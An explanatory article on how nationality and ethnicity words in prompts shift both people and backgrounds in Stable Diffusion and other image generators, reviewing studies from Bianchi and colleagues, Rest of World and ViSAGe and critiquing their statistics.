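# How nationality and ethnicity words change people and settings in Stable Diffusion images

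## How Stable Diffusion turns a nationality word into a picture

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which produce images from a written description called a prompt. Stability AI released the first widely used version in August 2022 and let anyone download it. Because outsiders can inspect every component, researchers came to use it as the usual test case for studying stereotypes (widely shared, generalized beliefs about a group) in generated images. Much of that research looks at what happens when the prompt contains an identity descriptor, a word that names a nationality, an ethnicity, a continent or a similar group.

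In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) changed "American" to "Ethiopian" in the prompt "a photo of an American man with his car." The American got a shiny new car and the Ethiopian a broken-down one, though neither prompt mentions the car's condition. Some change in the man's appearance is to be expected, but the change in the car is harder to explain. The explanation begins with how Stable Diffusion handles words.

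### From words to vectors

The first component of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Early versions used the text encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions, so that an image's vector would be closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. As a result, the vector for the phrase "a red bicycle" is close to the vectors for photographs of red bicycles.

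The usual yardstick for "near" is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared short test prompts about occupations with captions from Stable Diffusion's training data that mention the same occupations. The average score was 0.385, and it rose to 0.704 when only the captions closest to the prompts were used.

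Similarity scores from different encoders are not on the same scale. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) replaced "person" with "woman" in a large set of prompts and compared the text vectors before and after. The similarity was 0.909 in version 1.4 and 0.980 in version 2.0. Because the versions have different text encoders, the higher score doesn't by itself show that version 2.0 distinguishes the two prompts less. When they compared the finished images with a single CLIP model, the scores were almost the same, 0.794 and 0.797.

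A nationality word changes the vectors of the words after it as well as its own. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, a type of network in which each token's vector also takes in information from the tokens before it. In "a photo of an Ethiopian man with his car", the vectors for "man" and "car" therefore contain some information from "Ethiopian" before the model starts generating the image.

### From noise to picture

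Stable Diffusion generates images in a compressed form. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, called latent diffusion, mainly to save computing power. One network learns to shrink images to a small grid of numbers and to expand the grid again with little visible loss. The paper's text-to-image model shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a 64-by-64 grid in which each cell represents a patch eight pixels wide.

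A second network learns to remove noise from such grids. During training, the developers take a captioned image, compress it, add random noise and have the network predict the noise from the spoiled grid and the caption. Training then reduces the average of this error:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy grid at noise level t, c is the caption's vectors, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The error weights every cell of the grid equally, whether it shows a face, road or sky. The formula doesn't restrict nationality words to people, so if "Ethiopian" in a caption helps predict what the road looks like, training rewards the network for using the word there.

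To make a new image, the program starts from a grid of random noise determined by a number called the seed. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the program subtracts part of it. Rombach and colleagues used 200 to 250 steps for their text-to-image results, while ordinary users of the early versions often use about 50. A decoder then expands the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

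### How one word reaches the whole scene

The prompt enters at each of these steps, through cross-attention. Inside the denoising network, every grid cell gets a query vector, and every token gets a key vector and a value vector. With the queries stacked in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the operation is

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = MV

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how well each cell matches each token. The softmax function turns a cell's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the cell receives the average of the token values under those weights. Since every weight is positive, no part of the image shuts out any word completely.

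However, the weights are far from even. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted them for a picture of a bear and found that the bear's pixels draw mostly on the word "bear". But their other results suggest that "Ethiopian" could change more than the man. When they kept the seed fixed and replaced "lemon cake" with other kinds of cake, the structure of the image changed completely. Adding "white" to "dog" often changed the dog's shape. When they made the second run reuse the attention weights of the first, the composition was preserved, which is good evidence that the weights control the layout. They also found that the layout settles in the early steps, so a small early difference can determine what the later steps fill in. They used Google's Imagen model, but early versions of Stable Diffusion bring in text through the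 same kind of cross-attention.

A nationality word can also affect the picture more indirectly. At every step, the denoising network passes information between cells, both near and distant. Once some cells begin to resemble a dirt road, the cells around them tend to become whatever usually surrounds one, even if no word in the prompt refers to it.

Wu and colleagues found traces of both routes in Stable Diffusion. They generated images in sets of three from the same seed, using prompts that differed only in the word "person", "woman" or "man", and ran a detector to list the objects in each image. Objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for all three in most of their datasets. The rates for unnamed objects differed significantly, both in regions that cross-attention tied to a word, like a basket in a picnic scene, and in regions where no word had much weight, like grass. The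 test concerned gender, and the size of the effect may differ for nationality, but an identity descriptor affects the image through the same network and routes.

### The guidance setting

Left alone, this procedure tends to follow the prompt loosely. Nearly all users therefore apply guidance, a sampling setting that pushes the image harder towards the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised the common method. During training, the developers blank out the caption for a random share of the images, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a caption (the conditional prediction) and without one (the unconditional prediction). At each step of generation the program computes both and combines them:

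guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

With w = 0 the prompt has no effect. With w = 1 the program uses the conditional prediction as it stands. Anything above 1 overshoots, moving past the conditional prediction and away from the unconditional one. Rombach and colleagues set the value at 1.5 for a benchmark and at 10 for their showcase images, and 7.5 is a common default for Stable Diffusion. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, so their w is one lower for the same effect.)

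The formula has a direct consequence for a pair of prompts that differ in one word. From the same noisy grid, the unconditional prediction is the same for both, and it cancels when one guided prediction is subtracted from the other:

guided(Ethiopian) − guided(American) = w × [conditional(Ethiopian) − conditional(American)]

At w = 7.5, the program multiplies by 7.5 whatever difference the nationality word makes to its prediction, whether a patch of the image shows a road or a face.

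Ho and Salimans also explain that guidance roughly favours images whose captions a classifier could easily guess. In a toy example with three classes, stronger guidance moved each class away from the other two and concentrated most of it in a smaller region. If nationality words behave the same way, guidance should favour whatever distinguishes pictures with "Ethiopian" in the caption from pictures in general, which may be quite different from what is typical of Ethiopia. Guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less, and a recent survey, *Generative Models* (2026), describes the same trade-off.

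### What the prompt leaves out

A sentence about a man need not mention the ground he stands on, but a full-length photograph of him has to show earth or asphalt, a shirt of some colour, and a wall in some state of repair. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a model drawing a car must likewise settle all the car's characteristics, including the ones nobody specified. Researchers call prompts that leave such details open underspecified, and the default image is what the model produces from one.

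Nearly every prompt in the research on stereotypes is deliberately underspecified, to show what the model adds. The model's training captions are often much more detailed. Seshadri and colleagues quote one that describes a young, smiling female mechanic inspecting a joint on a car in a repair shop. They also show that "president" in training captions can refer to the head of a business association or a basketball team's president of operations, yet the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produces mostly national leaders, often American ones.

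The associations come from at least two places. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on images and captions from LAION, a public collection scraped from the web. Rombach and colleagues used a release with 400 million pairs. According to Seshadri and colleagues, versions 1.4 and 1.5 learned from the 2.3 billion English pairs in a later release, LAION-5B. The text encoder, CLIP, adds other associations because OpenAI trained it separately, on a collection it never published. A skew in the images may therefore have entered before Stable Diffusion's training began.

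Underspecification explains why the model has to choose a car, but not why it should choose a broken one. The same vague prompt could produce a different car for every seed, across the whole range of cars that Ethiopians drive. Any explanation of the stereotype has to cover both why the generated cars vary so little and why they are broken. Rombach and colleagues left open how far their method misrepresents its training data, and called it an important research question.

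### The versions

Audits of nationality and ethnicity words have mostly used these releases:

| Version | Release | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | August 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H |
| SDXL | July 2023 | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| 3 (Medium) | June 2024 | the two SDXL encoders and T5-XXL |
| 3.5 (Large, Large Turbo, Medium) | October 2024 | the same three as version 3 |

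OpenCLIP is an open reconstruction of CLIP with encoders trained on LAION data, so from version 2 onwards LAION influences how the prompt is encoded as well as how the image is generated. T5 is a language model that Google trained on text alone. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) reports that the SDXL model also has a denoising network three times the size of those in earlier versions. Versions 3 and 3.5 replace one-way cross-attention with a single transformer that processes words and image patches together, so each can influence the other. A word can still affect every patch, but we can't infer the size of the effect in version 3.5 from a result in version 1.4.

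Version 3.5 is still Stability AI's leading image model in late 2026, two years after its release. The company's product page, *Stable Diffusion 3.5*, calls it "our most powerful image model yet" and still offers SDXL. Amazon's cloud service is withdrawing most of the company's older models but keeping 3.5 Large, according to AWS's *Stability AI models*. Two statements in the company's release announcement, *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, bear on nationality prompts. The company warns that unspecific prompts may give less certain results because it deliberately allowed more variation between seeds. It also promises images "representative of the world, not just one type of person" without extensive prompting, but gives no measurements to support this.

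As the programmer Simon Willison notes, the creators of the original Stable Diffusion formed Black Forest Labs, which makes the newer FLUX models. The company launched in August 2024 with FLUX.1. FLUX.2 klein 4B, a small open model of the second generation, followed in January 2026. In October, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open model with 5.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The newest release dates from 3 December 2026, according to the company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026).

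FLUX 3 Image Klein is available as a download and through the company's online service. The online service offers "prompt upsampling", a form of prompt revision in which a language model rewrites the user's text before the image model receives it. Someone who types "an Ethiopian man with his car" there may get a picture based on a longer description, in which the language model has already specified the road and the shirt. An audit of the online service with upsampling switched on therefore tests both models, while an audit of the downloaded model tests the image model's own defaults.

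## Example-based studies of people, houses and cars

Bianchi and colleagues ran version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion directly, with default settings, so prompt revision did not affect their results. They presented the paper in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Most of their evidence on nationality consists of example images, as does much of the evidence that journalists and other researchers added over the next few years. Such examples show what kinds of images a model can produce, but they are weaker evidence of how often it produces them.

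### Men, cars and houses

The authors also ran the car prompt with "Iraqi", and the car was broken and in bad condition, like the one for "Ethiopian". Images for the prompt "[nationality] man with his house" followed the same pattern. In their summary for policymakers, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues add that the images reflected stereotypes about living conditions around the world.

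The prompt "an Ethiopian man" often produced someone who looked malnourished, while "an Iraqi man" could produce images of war and military force. Version 1.4 seems to have learned separate stereotypes for each country rather than a single one for all foreigners, and both resemble news coverage more than daily life.

Ethiopia is much poorer than the United States, so even a perfectly accurate model would give Ethiopian men older cars on average. The study compares the images with one another, not with the cars on Ethiopian roads. Wrecks are still an odd result, because few people in a poor country own a car, those who do are usually better off than their neighbours, and a man photographed with his car probably has one that works.

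### Household objects

To see what the model produces when the prompt names no place, the authors generated images of household objects. They took the objects from an earlier study that found that object-recognition systems work poorly on photographs from low-income countries. For each object, they generated 100 images with the prompt "a photo of [object]" and 100 more for each version that added a continent (North America, Asia or Africa).

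They then ran the images through CLIP's image encoder and averaged the vectors for each continent. If v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the images for continent k, the average is

m_k = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Each image from the plain prompt counted towards the continent whose average it most resembled, that is, the k with the highest cos(v, m_k). North America accounted for 100% of the backyards, 99% of the front doors, 99% of the armchairs and 96% of the kitchens. The plain images looked most different from the African ones, many of which suggested poverty.

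This is the paper's firmest result about places, because each figure is based on 100 images. It also suggests that "Ethiopian" may account for most of the difference between the two cars, since adding "American" may change little if the default image is already close to a North American one. A third prompt, "a photo of a man with his car", would have tested this.

The percentages are easy to overread, though. The test offered only three continents, so a kitchen that looked German or Brazilian still had to be assigned to North America, Asia or Africa. The method records which continent's average was closest but not by how much. The averages came from Stable Diffusion's own images, so the test compares the model's default kitchen with the American kitchens it generates, not with real ones. The policy summary therefore overstates the result when it describes 96% of the kitchens as "North American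 in style". The test does show that adding "in Africa" moves the picture a long way from the default, while adding "in North America" hardly moves it. The authors point out that this default doesn't reflect population, since most of the world's kitchens and front doors are outside North America.

### Prompts that ask for the opposite

The model drew a run-down house even when the prompt asked for a better one, which suggests it was not merely filling in a detail the prompt left out. When Bianchi and colleagues tried "a photo of an African man and his fancy house", the model still drew a simple hut or a broken structure. Asking for "his mansion" did no better. With "a photo of a wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit but the house stayed the same.

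The authors take the suit as a sign that the model confuses wealth with the West. That is debatable, because plenty of businessmen in Lagos and Nairobi wear suits, and "wealthy" in that prompt describes the man, not his house. The results of the other two prompts are harder to dispute, because "fancy" and "mansion" describe the building itself. Underspecification can't explain a hut when the user has asked for a mansion. In these images, "African" outweighed a word that contradicted the stereotype, a tendency that later researchers call stereotypical pull.

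For the same request, "African man and his mansion", Google Image Search returned a man in opulent African-style clothing in front of an ornate house. Such pictures therefore exist on the web, where Stable Diffusion's training images also came from, so a complete lack of them can't explain the model's output. But a search engine only has to find one good match among billions of pictures, while an image model tends to produce whatever usually goes with the words. The comparison also doesn't show how many such pictures were in the training data, or what captions they had.

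The authors also tested a general remedy, adding "from diverse cultures" to the prompt, which earlier research had found can make the people in the images more varied. It worked for software developers and flight attendants but not for "an exotic person" or "a terrorist". In 100 images for each of the last two prompts, the faces still had darker skin and other features that people associate with non-white or Middle Eastern groups. The authors suspect that the model treats "diverse" as meaning "different from white Americans", in which case the phrase would reinforce the pattern in these two prompts.

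Adding "white" to the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Most images of "a white poor person" still showed darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes, and many of the men in the images of "a white terrorist" had long beards. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the model is "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness. This goes beyond their evidence, since "most" implies that some images did separate them. A strong association and a complete inability look the same in a small sample, but they call for different remedies.

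### The same prompts in DALL-E

DALL-E, the image generator that OpenAI sells as an online service, was a useful comparison because the company had already tried to reduce its biases by filtering and rebalancing the training data. This seemed to work for occupations, where DALL-E drew people with a range of skin tones. But "An African man standing next to a house" still produced simpler and more worn-down houses than the same prompt with "American". DALL-E's images of household objects also followed the pattern in Stable Diffusion. Prompts that named no region gave images closest to those for North America, and adding "Africa" produced images that showed poverty.

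Bianchi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI dealt with occupations because computer scientists had studied them most. If that is right, a company can fix the faces in its images but leave stereotypes in the houses, and an audit of faces alone will miss those stereotypes.

Some of their other DALL-E comparisons are less evenly matched. They compare "a family in Kenya" with "a family in California", and "a car in Ethiopia" with "a car in California". California is one of the richest places in the world, so some difference is to be expected.

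When one prompt placed an African man and an American man next to a single house, DALL-E drew an American-looking house in good condition. The authors see this as a failure to separate race, nation and wealth. Another possible explanation is that DALL-E draws North American houses by default, since its objects looked North American whenever the prompt named no place. All the DALL-E images they show appeared on the first page of results, so they didn't have to search for bad examples.

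### Why the authors relied on striking examples

Bianchi and colleagues defend their use of examples by arguing that a new phenomenon without a settled theory needs qualitative description first, because researchers don't yet know what to count. They also cite psychological research in which vivid examples of a danger moved people to act more than statistics did. Finally, they wanted to offset the galleries on image-generation websites, which show pictures selected for their beauty.

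These are good reasons to print the pictures, but the paper shows only two random images for each nationality prompt and gives no frequencies, so readers can't tell how common such images are. If both images for "Ethiopian" show a broken car, that would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 100%. A model that drew broken cars 22% of the time would still produce two in a row in about 5% of attempts (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

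The selection of prompts makes this worse. The authors picked the images at random, but they set out to present prompts that gave striking results. Someone who tried twenty nationalities at that 22% rate should expect about one pair of broken cars by luck alone, and a paper that printed only that pair would mislead readers. That probably didn't happen here, because the cars, houses, men and objects all fit the same pattern, and the object test doesn't depend on two pictures. But "often" in "often generates malnourished men" could mean 30% or 90%, and the authors wrote that these stereotypes still needed systematic assessment.

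### Rest of World's counts

In October 2023, Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, published *How AI Reduces the World to Stereotypes*. The site's journalists used Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They wrote five prompts, for a person, a woman, a house, a street in the capital and a plate of food, and adapted each to China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. They generated 100 images for each combination, or 3,000 in total.

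Of the 100 images of "a Mexican person", 99 showed a sombrero or a similar hat. Of the 100 images of "an Indian person", 99 showed a man, nearly always one who looked over 60, and 92 showed a turban or similar headwear. At least two showed Native American-style feathered headdresses, apparently because "Indian" has two meanings. Chance affects the results from 100 images far less than those from a pair. By the same one-in-twenty standard, 99 hats in 100 images mean that Midjourney's underlying rate was at least about 95%.

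The settings were just as uniform. Most Nigerian houses looked run-down, with peeling paint or broken materials. Mexican houses were blocky and painted yellow, blue or coral, and most Indonesian ones had steep roofs and stood among palm trees. Almost every street in Beijing had red paper lanterns, and streets in New Delhi commonly had rubbish and visible smog. However, these prompts, unlike "a Mexican person", named a place, so local scenery was part of the request. The images of Chinese women, who stood in front of "oriental"-style floral backdrops, are better evidence that a word about people also changes the background.

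The results for the United States complicate Bianchi and colleagues' account. All 100 images of "an American person" contained a US flag, while no image of any other nationality contained a flag. A US flag also appeared on 84 of the 100 plates of American food. American houses tended to be gothic timber buildings that looked haunted. Midjourney therefore produced a caricature for "American" too, rather than treating it as a neutral baseline. However, the peeling paint in the Nigerian images suggests poverty, while the flags in the American ones do not. An auditor who measures only how far a nationality word changes the image would score both nationalities as stereotyped and miss this difference.

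Uniformity and inaccuracy are also separate faults, since a model could correct the clothing and still put everyone in it. Rest of World's interviews illustrate the difference. Sangeeta Kamat, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought many of the Indian men resembled a sadhu, a type of spiritual guru, but found even that clothing "excessive and atypical". Doyin Atewologun, who runs a consultancy on leadership and inclusion, saw a generalized mixture of head ties, bright colours and big necklaces in the Nigerian images, with no sign of which people the clothes belonged to.

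Apparent age and skin tone also varied with the word used for the person. In most countries the men appeared to be over 60, while most women appeared to be between 18 and 40. In four of the six countries, the typical image of "a woman" had skin at least two levels lighter than the typical image of "a person" on a six-level scale from dermatology.

The test had no prompt without a country, so it can't show how far each nationality word moved the image from Midjourney's default. Its categories are also loose ("or similar headwear"), and other people might count differently. They could recount the images themselves. *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, the Online Journalism Awards page on the prize that the project won, says Rest of World offered the complete set on GitHub.

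### The same stereotypes in other generators

Midjourney keeps its model and training data to itself, and a result from it need not hold for Stable Diffusion. AlgorithmWatch, in *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, objected that most of the well-known tests of 2023 had used Midjourney alone. Its examples include Rest of World's analysis and a list that BuzzFeed published in July of that year, with one AI-generated Barbie doll for each country. (The Lebanese Barbie stood on rubble and the South Sudanese one carried a gun, and BuzzFeed later took the list down.)

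The Washington Post tested Stable Diffusion in 2023. GeekWire's *AI imaging software generates a gallery of stereotypes* reports that the prompt "toys in Iraq" produced soldier figurines with guns, and "a home in India" produced a clay building on a dusty road. Neither prompt mentions a person. The journalists used SDXL, a later and much larger model than version 1.4, and it still associated Iraq with war.

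PetaPixel's *Which AI Image Generator is The Most Biased?* (2023) tested the Post's prompts on two other generators. For "toys in Iraq", Midjourney also produced armed toy soldiers in a war-torn landscape, but an older version of DALL-E produced ordinary toys without weapons, so the prompt does not always lead to images of guns. PetaPixel judged DALL-E the least stereotyped of the three generators overall. However, Bianchi and colleagues had found run-down African houses in DALL-E's images, so a generator that does well on one prompt can do badly on another. A ranking based on a handful of prompts, with a few images for each, mostly reflects which prompts the tester chose.

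The agreement between Stable Diffusion's and Midjourney's toy soldiers may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the two systems may not be independent. PetaPixel mentions a belief that Midjourney uses some of Stable Diffusion's technology, though nobody outside the company knows how much.

Leaver and Srdarov (2025) made a broader comparison in *Generative Imaginaries of Australia*, testing five tools: Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Meta AI, Midjourney and Dream Studio, Stability AI's own web service. In May 2024 they entered 55 short prompts into the tools and kept the first image or images each returned, about 700 in all. That comes to two or three images per prompt from each tool, not many more than in the paper by Bianchi and colleagues.

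*‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, an article for general readers by Leaver and Srdarov, compares images of houses. For "An Australian's house", Meta AI generated a suburban brick home with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "An Aboriginal Australian's house", it generated a grass-roofed hut on red dirt, with a fire pit in front and Aboriginal-style motifs on the walls. Leaver and Srdarov found a marked difference of this kind in all the tools they tested. These are their most useful prompts here because both concern the same country, so a difference in wealth between countries can't explain the result, though it might explain part of the contrast between the American and Ethiopian cars.

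On 10 August 2025, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, they repeated the two prompts in ChatGPT. They got a photorealistic red-brick house and a cartoonish hut in the outback, with dot painting in the sky. With one image per prompt, the test shows only that the contrast could still occur in a leading product in 2025. The cause is also unclear, because OpenAI's image services can revise prompts, so the hut may have come from the language model.

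### Doctors, patients and colonial photographs

Researchers in global health tried to make pictures that avoided the clichés of charity campaigns, using a tool that AlgorithmWatch identifies as Midjourney. According to the Ethox Centre, a bioethics institute at the University of Oxford, the team asked for a Black African doctor helping poor and sick White children, in the style of photojournalism, and got a White doctor helping Black African children. The team ended up with hundreds of pictures of white saviours and suffering Black patients.

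As with the mansion, the user asked for the opposite of the stereotype and got the stereotype. Another possible explanation is that the model mixed up the two descriptions. Image models of that period often did this, as readily with a red cube and a blue ball as with two people. If that were the cause, a request for a White doctor and Black children should also sometimes produce a Black doctor. Running this reversed prompt as often as the original would distinguish the two explanations.

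In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) gave Midjourney the prompt "doctors help children in Africa" and got an image with an elephant as the doctor. They use the image partly as a metaphor, and a single example can't show how often this happens. It does show that the word "Africa" can change who is in the picture as well as the background.

Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *‘We can see a savage’*, turned the test round and had Midjourney describe pictures in words. They used archival photographs from "human zoos", exhibitions that put colonized people on display in Europe and the United States from the 1870s to the 1930s, and analysed 3,800 captions. In 54.5% the authors found that the caption erased or flattened a culture, and in 41.6% that it reduced people to a simple ethnic type. They classed 28.4% as presenting people as strange or exotic,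 for example by calling traditional wedding clothes a "costume". Another 26.8% made people seem childlike, and 11.1% described them as animals or objects. (The figures add up to more than 100% because a caption can belong to several categories.)

This time there are thousands of cases and a percentage for each category, but the study tests how a model describes images in words, while a nationality prompt has a model turn words into images. The photographs are also an extreme sample, since the organizers of these exhibitions staged people to look exotic. Midjourney's captions repeat that staging instead of identifying it. We can't tell from them how Midjourney would describe an ordinary family photograph from the same places, or whether colonial photographs are the reason for the huts and broken cars.

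### When the background stays the same

*Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, a study of Stable Diffusion, reports that a prompt for a nurse typically produced a white nurse in a pristine hospital. When the researchers asked for an "Indian" nurse, the face changed but the background hardly did. People who collect striking examples tend to pass over cases like this, where little changes. The researchers made the observation while exploring the tool and, as with the car examples, there are no counts.

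They also regard the unchanged hospital as a bias, because the model put an Indian face into a scene from the Global North. So critics can fault a model for changing the background or for leaving it alone. Both complaints can be fair, but judging them requires knowing what hospitals in India look like and how much they vary, and the generated images don't show that.

The nurse example also suggests a limit to the effect. The word "nurse" already implies a hospital and a uniform, so adding "Indian" can change less, whereas "a man with his house" leaves nearly everything about the house open. If this is right, nationality words should change the setting most in vague prompts and least in prompts that already imply a specific scene. A few memorable pictures are not enough to test this. A test would need many nationalities, many kinds of scene, and a count that includes the images in which nothing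 changed.

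## Human annotators checking images of 135 nationalities

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (*ViSAGe*, 2024) counted stereotypes in Stable Diffusion's images of people from 135 nationalities. They used version 1.4, as Bianchi and colleagues had, but started from a list of known stereotypes instead of looking for prompts with striking results. Human annotators checked the images against the list. Since the prompts mention only a person, the study is more informative about faces and clothes than about houses and roads.

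### Stereotypes that can be seen

The list came from *SeeGULL*, an earlier dataset of 7,750 pairs such as "Mexican" and "sombrero". To build it, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) took 100 known stereotypes and had three language models suggest more like them. They kept the suggestions most distinctive of each country and showed each one to three annotators living in that part of the world. The annotators judged whether the belief was common in society, not whether they shared it. A pair entered the dataset if at least one of the three recognized it, and all three agreed on only 1,171 pairs.

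A second set of annotators came from the same regions but lived in North America, and they often knew different stereotypes. For example, all three in North America recognized the claim that Indians smell bad, while none of the three in South Asia did. Three annotators in North America recognized "poor" as a stereotype of Colombians, compared with one in Latin America. Where annotators live therefore partly determines which stereotypes count as well known.

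Many of SeeGULL's 1,994 attributes, such as "kind" and "intelligent", are hard to show in an image. For ViSAGe, Jha and colleagues asked three people about each attribute and kept it only if all three agreed that an image could show it. That left 385. Some are objects, like a sombrero, but viewers have to infer others, like "poor" and "fashionable", from clothes or surroundings.

Of the remaining stereotypes, Australians have 63, Mexicans 46 and Indians 34, while about 30 groups, including Ukrainians, Canadians and the Swiss, have only one each.

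### Fifteen images per nationality

For each nationality, the researchers generated five images with each of three prompts (for example, "a photo of an Ethiopian person", "a portrait of an Ethiopian person" and "an Ethiopian person"), making 15 images per group and 2,025 in all. With each image, annotators saw the group's visual stereotypes mixed with an equal number of randomly chosen visual attributes not associated with the group. They ticked every attribute they could see and drew a box around the part of the image that supported their choice. Three annotators judged each image-attribute pair, and the dataset covers 40,057 pairs, about 20 per image.

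The annotators were not told which nationality the prompt had named. Someone who knows that a picture is supposed to show a Bangladeshi may be quicker to see poverty in it. But the attributes they chose from could reveal the nationality. For example, one attribute they marked in the images of Mexicans was an ethnic slur, which describes nothing visible beyond "looks Mexican".

### From ticks to ratios

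The basic measure is the likelihood of an attribute a for a group g. If the annotators saw the attribute n times across the group's images and ticked it k times, then

L(a, g) = k / n

The attribute "poor" had a likelihood of 0.5 for Bangladeshis. With 15 images and three annotators, there would be 45 judgments, so the annotators ticked "poor" 22 or 23 times. Jha and colleagues take this to mean that about half the images showed poverty, but the same number could also come from annotators who disagreed about nearly every image. Even if eight of the 15 images did show poverty, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

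To compare groups, the researchers averaged the likelihoods of all the group's stereotypes and divided the result by the average for the random attributes. They call this ratio the stereotypical tendency:

θ(g) = L(stereotypes, g) / L(random, g)

The random attributes act as a control. Annotators who tick generously, or images vague enough to suggest almost anything, should raise both averages. For Bangladeshis the averages were 0.26 and 0.03, and the published ratio is 7.38. (Dividing the rounded figures gives 8.7, an early sign of how sensitive the ratio is to its denominator.)

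Across all groups, stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as random ones. The published tables cover 105 groups, because the researchers left out those with only one visual stereotype. In these tables, the average likelihood is about 0.12 for stereotypes and 0.04 for random attributes, so annotators ticked a typical stereotype about one time in eight. The share of images with at least one stereotype may be higher, because an image can show one stereotype without the others. For example, a picture of a Mexican in a sombrero may show none of the other 45 attributes on the list.

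### Why a high ratio can mean few stereotypes

| Group | Stereotype likelihood | Random likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togolese | 0.35 | 0.00 | infinite |
| Bangladeshis | 0.26 | 0.03 | 7.38 |
| Mexicans | 0.20 | 0.09 | 2.17 |
| Swedes | 0.10 | 0.00 | infinite |
| Danes | 0.10 | 0.00 | infinite |
| Nigerians | 0.08 | 0.00 | 27.30 |
| Thais | 0.01 | 0.00 | infinite |

According to the paper, images of Nigerians were 27 times more likely to contain stereotypical attributes than random ones, while the ratio for images of Mexicans was about 2. Yet annotators ticked Mexican stereotypes more than twice as often as Nigerian ones. The Nigerian ratio is higher because they hardly ever ticked a random attribute for images of Nigerians.

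When the denominator is that small, a few ticks determine the ratio. The Nigerian figures imply that annotators ticked a random attribute about once in 340 showings. Liberians have the highest finite ratio, 75, which implies about one tick in 225 showings. Five attributes shown 45 times each would give 225 showings, so the highest ratio in the study may depend on a single tick. If so, a second tick would have halved it to 37.5, and no ticks would have made it infinite.

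For 20 groups, annotators ticked no random attributes, so the ratio of stereotypical to random attributes is undefined. Jha and colleagues write that images of Togolese, Swedes and Danes contained only stereotypical attributes and no random ones. The same is true of Thais, although annotators ticked a Thai stereotype only about once in 100 showings.

At the other end, 18 groups, including the French, Spaniards and Colombians, have ratios below 1, meaning their images matched random attributes more often than their own stereotypes. People from Nepal appear at both ends of the scale because SeeGULL lists "Nepali" and "Nepalese" as separate groups. The two words mean the same thing, but one has a ratio of 5.94 and the other 0.62.

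The likelihoods are steadier than the ratios and better show how often annotators saw a stereotype, but they don't measure accuracy. Sudanese people have the highest stereotype likelihood, 0.38, and annotators most often ticked "dark", "thin", "skinny" and "underweight" for them. "Dark" accurately describes many Sudanese people, and the other three words mean nearly the same thing, so an annotator can tick all three for one thin figure.

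### Offensive and inoffensive stereotypes

SeeGULL also rates how offensive each attribute would be as a generalization about a group, from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). "Gangsters" scored 4, "poor" 2.3 and "rich" −1. For ViSAGe, Jha and colleagues took the stereotypes that annotators had found in a group's images, averaged their ratings and multiplied the average by the group's stereotype likelihood:

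O(g) = L(stereotypes, g) × average rating

Swedes can therefore be strongly stereotyped without the stereotypes being offensive. If every attribute that annotators recognized in the Swedish images had the lowest rating, the score would be 0.10 × (−1) = −0.10. If "poor" were typical of the attributes found for Bangladeshis, the score would be 0.26 × 2.3, or about 0.60. The study lists Swedes, Danes, Norwegians, Australians and Nepalese as the least offensively depicted groups. It found more offensive depictions of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia.

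Jordanians are among the five most offensively depicted groups, but their stereotype likelihood is only 0.02. By the formula, their score can't exceed 0.08, even if every attribute were rated 4, the maximum. Bangladeshis should easily score higher, yet they are not in the top five. The published map shows normalized scores, and the normalization may have removed the effect of the likelihood. If so, the ranking reflects how insulting a group's stereotypes are more than how often they appear.

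Only three annotators, all in North America, rated the offensiveness of each attribute, and they rated it as a word, without seeing any image. "Poor" therefore gets the same score in a picture of a Thai person as in a picture of a Colombian, and no one from either country rated it.

### The pull test

Jha and colleagues also tried to measure stereotypical pull for all 135 groups. They define it as a model's tendency to produce stereotypical images even when the prompt is neutral or explicitly asks for something non-stereotypical. Bianchi and colleagues had shown this tendency in a few examples.

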